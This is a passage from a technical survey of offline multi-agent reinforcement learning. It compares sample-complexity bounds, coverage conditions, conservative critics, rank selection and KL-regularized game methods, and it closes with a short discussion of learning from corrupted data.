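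The theorem requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, although rewards may depend on everyone. Let C_a be the largest density ratio for one agent's actions, and C_s the largest for one agent's states under any policy it could follow. With n samples per step, the equilibrium gap is at most of order

C_a · (C_s^K · H^(6K+2) · (2N²)^(K−1) / n)^(1/(3K+2)),

up to logarithms and the complexity of the function classes. For a fixed rank, the required sample size is polynomial in the number of agents, but the rate is slow:

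| Interaction rank | One-step games | Data needed to halve the error | Markov games | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

The rate is slow because the proof relies on the χ² penalty to keep the other agents' policies close to the logged data. Strengthening the penalty increases the bias in the result, while weakening it lets those policies drift.

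When C_a is finite, the distribution-shift theorem implies a better rate, which Zhan and colleagues do not state. Every agent's policies then have density ratios of at most C_a, so the estimated payoffs of all independent joint policies are accurate to order n^(−1/2). The agents can run a no-regret learning rule on these estimates without a penalty and reach a coarse correlated equilibrium at the same rate. The theorem with the slower rate is still useful when some actions are missing from the log, because it also bounds the gain from deviations that stay close to the logging policy.

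The table below compares the sample sizes for a one-step game of rank 2 with four actions per agent, uniform logging and a target error of 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and assumes that fitting p parameters to n records gives a mean squared error of p/n.

| Bound | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, general-sum games | 420 billion | 3.5 quintillion |
| Zhan and colleagues' theorem | 2.3 trillion | 19 trillion |
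| Distribution-shift argument without a penalty | 5 million | 22 million |

Cui and Du bound the sum of the agents' gains rather than the largest gain, but this explains only a small part of the difference at 20 agents. At ten agents, the published low-rank theorem does not yet improve on their bound, although its algorithm requires far less computation.

The coverage condition is all-policy coverage for each agent separately. The product C_s·C_a never exceeds the unilateral coefficient. The theorem assumes that the logged agents acted independently, so it doesn't contradict Cui and Du's impossibility result. In the two games that share a log, independent players would eventually have produced the missing pair (a2, b1), because one player sometimes chose a2 and the other sometimes chose b1.

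In the main experiment, 50 agents each chose a number between −1 and 1, and an agent's reward was its own number times the sum of all the numbers, divided by √50. The data came from uniform random play. The methods differed only in their critic, and all of them updated their policies with TD3+BC, which maximizes the critic while keeping actions close to the logged ones. Over ten trials, the rank-2 critic reached the smallest equilibrium gap by a clear margin, followed by a critic for the full joint action and then a rank-1 critic.

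The rank-1 critic fails because the other agents' numbers average zero in the log. It can learn only that an agent's reward rises with the square of its own number, so each agent moves to one extreme or the other regardless of which one the others have chosen. In online training, new data would show what the others are doing now. In a second game, where each agent's reward was the square of its own number, the rank-1 and rank-2 critics both did well. The joint-action critic stayed at a gap of at least 0.98 out of a possible 1, which shows that a critic can be too general as well as too simple.

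### Choosing the rank from the log

These results assume that the rank is known. The usual way to choose a model is to compare prediction errors on held-out records, but these errors measure how well a model predicts logged play, not departures from a proposed equilibrium. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, give an example in which two agents each play action 1 with probability p, and a model leaves out a payoff of size c that occurs only when both do. The mean squared error is c²p² in the log but c²p once the first agent switches to action 1. At p = 0.1, the held-out error is a tenth of the error after the switch.

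Their method, Selective Interaction-Rank Validation, applies to one-step games with known logging probabilities. It uses half the log to fit a model of each rank and find a coarse correlated equilibrium of each model. It then mixes each equilibrium equally with the logging policy to form a candidate policy. It uses the other half of the log to compute confidence intervals for every model's squared error under every candidate policy and every single-player deviation from it. The method returns the lowest rank whose largest upper bound on this error is within 0.002 of the smallest such maximum across ranks. It returns nothing if any candidate or deviation uses joint actions that the logging policy never takes, or if the intervals are too wide.

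The returned policy comes with a certificate, an upper bound on its true equilibrium gap. The certificate adds up three quantities:

- the gap that the fitted model predicts;
- the square root of the upper bound on the model's squared error under the policy;
- the square root of the same bound under the worst departure.

The probability that the method returns a policy whose gap exceeds its certificate is at most 5%. This is weaker than a 5% failure rate among returned policies. If the method returns a policy 46% of the time, up to 11% of those policies could violate their certificates. The guarantee also does not imply that the chosen rank is the true one, or that the policy is better than one chosen by held-out error.

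Wang and colleagues tested the method on three-player games with two actions per player, using 2,048 random games for each of five payoff families. It returned an answer in 92% of the 184,320 runs in which every joint action had some chance of being logged, and correctly returned no answer in the other 61,440 runs. Payoffs ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, so no player could gain more than 0.56 by changing strategy. The median certificate was 0.27, which excluded only about half of that possible range. The true gap was typically 28% of the certificate.

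The effect on the policies was modest. In games of rank 1 and 2, the method did exactly as well as choosing a model by held-out error. In rank-3 games, it reduced the average gap by 0.005. When the true rank was not among the candidates and noise varied across joint actions, it reduced the average gap by 0.014 but did worse in 26% of the games. Ranking models by their estimated error on the same policies, without confidence intervals, gave larger average improvements but no certificate.

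In a separate set of congestion games, the certificates became much less useful as the number of players grew:

| Players | Joint actions | Runs with an answer | Runs with a certificate of 0.30 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 32 | 74% | 57% |
| 8 | 256 | 46% | 15% |

The main reason is that the method computes a separate confidence interval for each joint action, so the check doesn't use low rank. Assuming low rank can save an exponential amount of data, but checking the assumption this way requires much of the data that would have been saved.

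### Conservative neural critics

Neural-network methods rarely compute confidence intervals. A common substitute is conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-agent method from 2020. While fitting the critic, CQL lowers the values of actions the current policy would choose and raises those of logged actions.

*Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first evidence that this works poorly in teams. In its version of the Spread task, agents on a line had to cover an equal number of landmarks. As the team grew from one agent to five, CQL's improvement over the logging policy shrank sharply.

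Pan and colleagues attribute the drop in performance as agents were added to the policy update, which follows the critic's gradient and can stop at a local peak. One badly placed agent can spoil the result for the whole team. More updates or a higher learning rate did not help. In a version of the task without cooperation, performance did not fall as agents were added. Coverage of joint actions is not the obvious explanation for the drop, because each agent's critic took only that agent's own observation and action as input.

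Their remedy, OMAR, samples several actions, finds one that the critic rates highly, and pulls the policy towards it. It outperformed CQL at every team size, with a larger advantage for teams than for a single agent. This supports their explanation, since OMAR changes how the policy uses the critic. The theoretical bounds do not describe this difficulty, because they assume that the learner can find the best action or apply an exact softmax update. The separate critics may also have contributed to the difficulty, since they average over the teammates' logged actions, as the rank-1 critic does.

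Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the growth of CQL's penalty as agents are added, a problem that the theory does describe. If CQL treats a team as one agent, the size of its penalty depends on the χ² divergence between the joint policy and the logging policy. For independent agents, 1 plus this divergence is a product of one factor per agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

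Their method, CFCQL, computes a penalty for each agent by changing only that agent's action and keeping the others' logged actions, then takes a weighted average. With ten agents, four actions each and uniform logging, the penalties compare as follows:

| Each agent's probability of its preferred action | Joint penalty | CFCQL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with the rest split equally | 17 | 0.33 |
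| 100% | 1,048,575 | 3 |

Reducing the weight on the joint penalty would not solve the problem, because the penalty grows about 60,000-fold as the agents become certain of their actions. Shao and colleagues prove that CFCQL still underestimates the policy's value if its weight is large enough, but their proof assumes that the logged agents acted independently. If they did not, CFCQL's penalty directly lowers only the values of joint actions that differ from a logged one in a single agent's choice. For example, if a log of three agents contains only (0, 0, 0), nothing directly lowers the value of (1, 1, 0), and the method depends on how the network generalizes.

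In *B3C*, Kim and Sycara (2026) return to the simpler TD3+BC, which earlier papers had found did little better than the policies that produced the logged data. They observe that giving the critic more weight relative to imitation improves results but often makes the critic's values diverge. B3C prevents this by capping the next-state value in the critic's target at the highest total reward of any logged episode.

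They tested it on Spread with three agents and on two pursuit tasks with three and four predators. The table shows their average results over the three tasks, on a scale where the random data score 0 and the expert data score 100.

| Method | Expert data | Medium data | Mixed training data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, earlier settings | 111 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| OMAR | 114 | 63 | 43 | 8 |
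| CFCQL | 117 | 76 | 66 | 70 |
| TD3+BC, retuned | 110 | 89 | 68 | 92 |
| B3C | 117 | 96 | 69 | 93 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier TD3+BC results comes from retuning, not from the cap. Kim and Sycara tuned the weights separately for each task. If they tuned them using test runs, the results make both methods look better than they should, because a learner with only logged data cannot make such runs. The cap mainly makes results more consistent. On the four-predator task with random data, it reduced the standard deviation across five runs from 50 to 17.

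A further pursuit experiment varied the number of agents:

| Predators | Imitation only | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 ± 4 | 97 ± 6 |
| 6 | 75 ± 20 | 91 ± 12 |
| 9 | 86 ± 48 | 105 ± 17 |

Without the cap, the critic's values diverged faster in larger teams and results varied more, although the average did not fall. Kim and Sycara attribute this to the growing number of joint actions missing from the log. The theory describes that cause but not the divergence itself, because the bounds assume that the learner finds a critic that fits the data.

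The cap is also a weaker safeguard than pessimism, because an action without records can still receive a value as high as the return of the best logged episode. Kim and Sycara give no theoretical guarantee, and the method sometimes fails. In a simulated running task with six agents, B3C reached a return of only 1,103 on a mixture of expert and medium data that had an average return of 2,486. None of the other methods exceeded 1,211.

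Their comparison of critic designs is more directly relevant to interaction rank. They combined the agents' individual critics by addition, with a network in which a higher individual value could never lower the team's value, or with an unrestricted network. The unrestricted network generally did best, whereas earlier online experiments had found the restricted one competitive. Like the 50-agent experiment, this result suggests that a critic needs to represent interactions between agents when no new data can be collected as their policies change.

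## 2026: regularization in place of pessimism

The methods so far guard against thin data by lowering value estimates or widening the range of values they consider. Several papers from 2026 instead change the game by penalizing each player for departing from a known reference policy. In April, *Beyond Pessimism* proved that in one-step zero-sum games with this penalty, a learner can fit the payoffs by ordinary least squares, solve the fitted game and reach an equilibrium with an error of order 1/n. Later papers extended the idea to more players and to potential games. But the faster rate holds only for the penalized game, and single-agent results show that pessimism can reach the same rate with less coverage.

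### The penalized game

In the zero-sum version, payoffs g lie between −1 and 1, player 1 maximizes and player 2 minimizes

J(π_1, π_2) = E[g(a_1, a_2)] − (1/η) · KL(π_1 ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) · KL(π_2 ‖ π_ref).

A small η means a strong penalty. Against a fixed opponent, player 1's best response is a softmax,

π_1(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η · h(a)),

where h(a) is the average payoff of action a against that opponent. With a uniform reference, an action that pays 0.1 more than another is 1.1 times as likely at η = 1 and 4 times as likely at η = 13.9. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique.

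The main application is language model training, where the reference is an existing model, an action is a response to a prompt, and g measures how often people prefer one response to another. Developers want the new model to stay close to the existing one, so the penalty is part of the goal in this setting.

### Why the error falls as 1/n

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had analyzed the same game with pessimistic estimates and obtained a rate of n^(−1/2). The one term left in the proof is the amount by which the pessimistic estimate understates the payoff when the equilibrium policy plays against an opponent computed from the data. It is proportional to the margin of error, which shrinks as n^(−1/2).

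*Beyond Pessimism* uses the curvature of the penalty, which makes the loss proportional to the square of the margin of error:

1. If a player uses π instead of its best response π†, it loses exactly KL(π ‖ π†)/η.
2. Two softmax policies whose exponents differ by at most z have a KL divergence of at most z²/2. If the learner's estimates of h(a) are off by at most e, the exponents differ by at most ηe, so the loss is at most ηe²/2. At η = 1, an error of 0.1 costs at most 0.005. Without a penalty, the same error can make the wrong action look best, and the loss is then proportional to e itself.
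3. In a game, the opponent's policy also depends on the estimates. Let E be the largest error in any action's average payoff against the equilibrium opponent. The learned policies then differ from the equilibrium by at most 2ηE in total, counting the absolute differences in both players' probabilities.
4. Combining these steps, each player's part of the equilibrium gap is at most (2η + 10η³) times the average of E².
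5. Under unilateral coverage, the average of E² is at most C times the mean squared error on the log. Least squares makes that error of order 1/n.

Step 3 depends on the zero-sum structure. Let Δ be the matrix of payoff errors, and let u and v be the differences between the two players' learned and equilibrium policies. The product uᵀΔv measures errors on joint actions where both players depart from equilibrium. It enters one player's optimality condition with a plus sign and the other's with a minus sign, so it cancels, and only errors on departures by a single player remain.

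With |G| candidate payoff functions and failure probability δ, the gap is of order

(η + η³) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n.

### Which joint actions need records

Learning with the penalty still requires coverage. The equilibrium policies are softmax policies, so they give positive probability to every action in the reference's support. If each joint action has its own unknown payoff, unilateral coverage requires data on every joint action the reference allows, as all-policy coverage does. The unilateral coefficient can still be smaller, because it gives less weight to joint actions that the equilibrium rarely uses.

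The two zero-sum games that share a log missing only (a2, b1) show what the penalty does when coverage fails. Take a uniform reference and a learner that fills the missing cell with 0.5, halfway between the two possible rewards. With unlimited records of the other cells, the penalized gap is the same in both games:

| η | Gap that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 |

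At η = 1, the missing reward hardly matters because the penalty keeps both players' strategies close to 50/50. At η = 20, the loss is nearly 0.25, the amount no algorithm can avoid in the original games.

An action outside the reference policy's support carries an infinite penalty, so the theory excludes it as a possible deviation. That is reasonable for two copies of a language model in training, but the penalty may not apply to a real opponent.

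### Self-play and longer games

Solving the fitted game exactly can take a lot of computation, so *Beyond Pessimism* also analyzes a self-play version, which needs no new data. Both players start at the reference policy. In each round, a player computes its best response to the opponent's current policy, then averages the logarithms of that response and its own current policy. The best response gets weight 2/(t+1) in round t. After T rounds, the last pair of policies has the error above plus a term of order η/√T. With the constants in the proof and η = 1, reducing this extra term to 0.01 takes about 6 million rounds.

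Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the method to games with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, fitting Q-functions by least squares and solving a penalized game at each state. They state an error of order η·H⁵·C/n, but their theorem assumes that

η ≤ 1 / (4H² · (1 + log(1/α)/η)),

where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²). The right-hand side is at most 0.25, while log(1/α) is at least 0.69 for any reference that mixes two or more actions. Only a deterministic reference satisfies the condition, and then the penalty forces both players to copy it, which leaves nothing to learn.

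The log(1/α) term may be an artifact, because the equilibrium values of the penalized game stay within the range of the payoffs whatever α is. Even without it, the condition would require η ≤ 1/(4H²), which at H = 20 keeps every action's probability within about 1.3% of the reference. The 1/n rate is therefore not yet established in any useful case for zero-sum games longer than one step. The one-step theorem is more solid because it has no such condition.

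### General-sum games and a known reference

In May 2026, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* extended the one-step result to m players, each with a separate reward between 0 and 1. It replaced unilateral coverage with reference-anchored coverage, a condition from *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Under this condition, the data must cover every joint policy in which one player plays any policy and the others follow the reference policy. The reference policy is given, so the learner can estimate the coverage coefficient before finding the equilibrium.

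The learner fits each player's reward by least squares and finds a Nash equilibrium of the fitted, penalized game. The proof no longer has the zero-sum cancellation, but it has another one. A player's possible gain is the value of its best response minus the value of its current policy. At an equilibrium of the fitted game these are the same policy, and the other players behave identically in both calculations. If the fitted rewards overrate this policy by 0.1, they overrate both values by 0.1, and the difference is still correct. Only squared errors remain, so the total gap is of order

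m · η · exp(ηm) · C · log(|Q|/δ) / n,

where |Q| is the number of candidate reward functions.

Because computing a Nash equilibrium can take too long, the paper adds a self-play algorithm that returns a mixture of the joint policies from T rounds and approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players' actions are correlated in a mixture. For example, if two players always go left together or right together, one player's departure from the plan can also produce left–right or right–left. The errors in the estimated values of following the plan and departing from it then come from different joint actions and do not cancel. The total error is the sum of a statistical error of order m · √(exp(ηm) · C/n) and an optimization error of order mη/T.

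Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the Nash algorithm already finds a coarse correlated equilibrium at the rate 1/n. The slower rate therefore comes from the fast algorithm, or at least from its current proof, rather than from the correlation in the equilibrium, which is the paper's explanation.

### The factor exp(ηm)

The exponential factor arises because the data cover opponents who follow the reference policy, while the learned opponents follow a softmax. With rewards between 0 and 1, each opponent's learned policy makes an action at most exp(η) times as likely as the reference policy does. The proof applies this factor once for each of the m − 1 opponents and rounds the count up to m.

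The value of exp(ηm) becomes very large when the penalty is weak. With two players, a uniform reference over four actions and η = (log 4)/0.1, or about 13.9, it is 4^20, or about 10^12. Replacing m with m − 1 reduces it to about a million.

Most of this is slack in the bound. Because no probability exceeds 1, a policy can give an action at most 4 times the probability that a uniform reference over four actions gives it. So exp(η(m − 1)) can be replaced by 4^(m−1) whenever that is smaller. For two players, this reduces the factor from 10^12 to 4.

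Anchoring coverage to the reference makes the condition easier to check but does not remove the exponential growth with the number of players. With ten players, the factor 4^9 is 262,144. If the log came from uniform random play, the reference-anchored coefficient is 4, and multiplying the two gives 1,048,576. This is the density ratio for ten independent agents with four actions each, which low interaction rank was meant to avoid.

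The factor is harmless when η(m − 1) is below 2, since exp(η(m − 1)) is then below 7.4. The equilibrium is also easy to compute in that range, because repeated best responses bring the players closer to it in every round. With ten players, however, η must be below 0.22 to stay in that range. The odds of a player choosing its best action over its worst are then at most 1.25 times the odds under the reference.

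### Potential games and teams

Chen and Zhang's result on α-potential games is the closest of these to cooperative learning. Such a game has a single function of the joint policy, shared by all players. When one player changes its policy, the change in its return differs from the change in this function by at most α. A team with a common reward has α = 0, and the function is the expected reward minus all the players' penalties.

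Their first theorem assumes an exact equilibrium of the fitted game and has the same 1/n rate as the general-sum result, with m − 1 in the exponent. Its proof does not need the potential. The potential matters for their second algorithm, in which each player moves part of the way towards its best response in every round. These moves raise the potential, so the players approach a Nash equilibrium without a solver. The output is the joint policy of one randomly chosen round, in which the players act independently, so the errors still cancel to first order. The gap is of order

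m^(3/2)/√T + m·α + m · η · exp(η(m − 1)) · C/n,

up to logarithms. The optimization error falls to order 1/n after about n² rounds, which is a million rounds for 1,000 samples. With ten players and α = 0.05, the middle term is 0.5 and more data do not reduce it. Any finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α, but the guarantee says little when α is large.

For a team, the theorem has the same weakness as the earlier results for independent learners, because it bounds the equilibrium gap rather than the distance from the best joint policy. In the earlier 0-or-1 game, a team earns 1 if both agents play 0 but only 0.6 if both play 1. If the reference plays 1 with probability 0.9 and η = 20, the agents, which start at the reference, move towards playing 1 even with unlimited data. The equilibrium gap goes to zero, and the reward minus both penalties is about 0.59. Both playing 0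 is another equilibrium of the same penalized game, worth about 0.77.

### What the fast rate is worth in the original game

An exact equilibrium of the penalized game may not be an equilibrium of the original game. With a uniform reference over A actions, the penalty is at most log A/η, so each player can gain up to that much in the original game by changing its policy. With four actions, keeping this gain below 0.1 requires η = 13.9.

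At that η, the constant 2η + 10η³ in the zero-sum bound is about 27,000. The 1/n bound is therefore smaller than a pessimistic n^(−1/2) bound with the same coverage coefficient only once both are down to a few ten-thousandths, hundreds of times smaller than the 0.1 that the penalty introduces.

Making the total error ε arbitrarily small requires η to grow in proportion to 1/ε. The zero-sum bound then requires on the order of η³/ε, or 1/ε⁴, samples, a rate of n^(−1/4). The general-sum argument contains η instead of η³, so with the density ratio capped as above, it requires on the order of 1/ε² samples, the ordinary rate of n^(−1/2). These papers therefore do not improve on the earlier exponents for the original game. They instead benefit users who want the penalty for its own sake and can keep η moderate.

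### Pessimism reaches the same rate for one agent

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study the one-step problem for a single agent, using data logged by the reference policy. They fit the rewards by least squares, subtract a margin of error and apply the softmax. They prove a 1/n rate for this method under single-policy coverage, whereas earlier work had obtained that rate without pessimism but only under all-policy coverage.

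The difference can be large. Suppose the reference picks a common action 99.9% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time. The common action gives a reward of 0.5. The rare one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A log of 1,000 records contains the rare action about once, and that record may show a reward of 1. At η = 20, a learner without pessimism then multiplies the odds of the rare action by exp(20 · 0.5), or about 22,000, and chooses it 96% of the time. It loses about 0.7, with 0.38 from lower reward and the rest from the regularization penalty. A pessimistic learner subtracts more than 1 from an estimate based on a single record, so it almost never chooses the rare action.

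In this example, the all-policy coefficient is 1,000 and the single-policy coefficient is about 1. The example also limits a claim by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that actions with almost no probability under the reference stay negligible whatever their estimated value. The claim holds for actions the reference never takes, but if the penalty is weak enough, the exponential can outweigh a rare action's small probability.

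This comparison explains why the zero-sum result can do without pessimism. If the opponent has only one action, unilateral coverage requires data covering every policy of the other player, which is all-policy coverage. Competitive games therefore already require the broad data that a learner without pessimism needs. Because a single agent or a team doesn't otherwise need such broad data, dropping pessimism in those settings requires more data. A team with a one-step problem can be treated as one agent, so the result of Zhao, Ji and colleagues applies directly. The team can then approach the best penalized joint policy, not just an equilibrium, from data that cover that policy.

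*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) restates their results as an upper bound of order η·D*·log N/n on the error and a lower bound of order η·C*·log N/n on every algorithm's worst-case error. Here N measures the size of the reward class, C* is the single-policy density ratio and D* is its counterpart for a function class. The bounds nearly match, but a gap remains because D* and C* can differ by more than a constant factor. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also uses a pessimistic algorithm, and reaches the 1/n rate with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped.

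For a single agent, a penalty does replace pessimism in one case, when it curves more strongly than KL, as the χ² divergence does. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for such penalties with no pessimism and no coverage coefficient. In the example above, moving entirely to the rare action incurs a penalty of 6.9/η under KL and 999/η under χ². The χ² penalty is so steep that a lucky record cannot move the policy far. None of the 2026 game papers uses such a penalty.

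The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the function class. The coefficients C and D differ between rows.

| Problem | Coverage | Pessimism | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, one step (*Beyond Pessimism*) | unilateral | no | (η + η³)·C/n |
| General-sum, Nash | reference-anchored | no | m·η·exp(ηm)·C/n |
| General-sum, coarse correlated | reference-anchored | no | m·√(exp(ηm)·C/n) |
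| Single agent, earlier bound | all-policy | no | η·D/n |
| Single agent (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | single-policy | yes | η·D*/n |

### Private information and corrupted data

Pessimism remains the standard tool when there is no reference policy to stay close to. In October 2026, *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* applied it to one-step zero-sum games in which each player sees a public context and a private type, such as a bidder's valuation in an auction. The log records both players' types, but each player must later act on only the public context and its own type.

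The algorithm estimates how often each pair of types occurs, lowers the estimated reward of every joint action by a margin of error, and solves a linear program for each public context. If each player has K types, the policy's shortfall against its worst opponent is of order

K · √(C·S·A/n),

where S counts the combinations of context and types, and A the joint actions. A version for large function classes has an error of order 1/√n + 1/√T.

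The coverage condition requires unilateral coverage of an equilibrium among policies that respect the information limits. For every number of types K of at least 3, the paper constructs a game and a log in which the coverage coefficient is 4K, compared with 4K² for the same game with full information. With other logs, the full-information coefficient is smaller. The difference comes entirely from the change of equilibrium, because the two coefficients are equal at the same policy, even though a fully informed opponent has more possible deviations. A small coefficient does not guarantee that a small sample is enough, because the factor of K in the error multiplies the required sample size by K².

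The paper shows that pessimism works in these games, but it doesn't compare pessimism with a penalized method, so it doesn't establish that pessimism is necessary. However, the paper targets the original payoff, and the penalized results give no better exponent for that payoff.

Corrupted data are another reason for caution. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* gives a guarantee for this case that includes a term of order √ε, where ε is the fraction of altered data. When the dataset is large, that term is larger than any difference between 1/n and n^(−1/2).

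The proofs for penalized games assume uncorrupted data with independent noise. An adversary who controls 1% of the records in a log can rewrite every record of a joint action that appears in 1% of them. If this raises an action's estimated payoff by 1, the softmax with η = 13.9 multiplies that action's odds by about a million.

With a strong penalty, the squared-error argument would give some protection against false labels. False labels that stay within the payoff range raise the mean squared error on the log by at most order ε, so the one-step zero-sum bound would grow by order (η + η³)·C·ε. For small η, this is better than growth of order √ε, although the bound again applies to the penalized game. None of the 2026 papers on penalized games states such a result.
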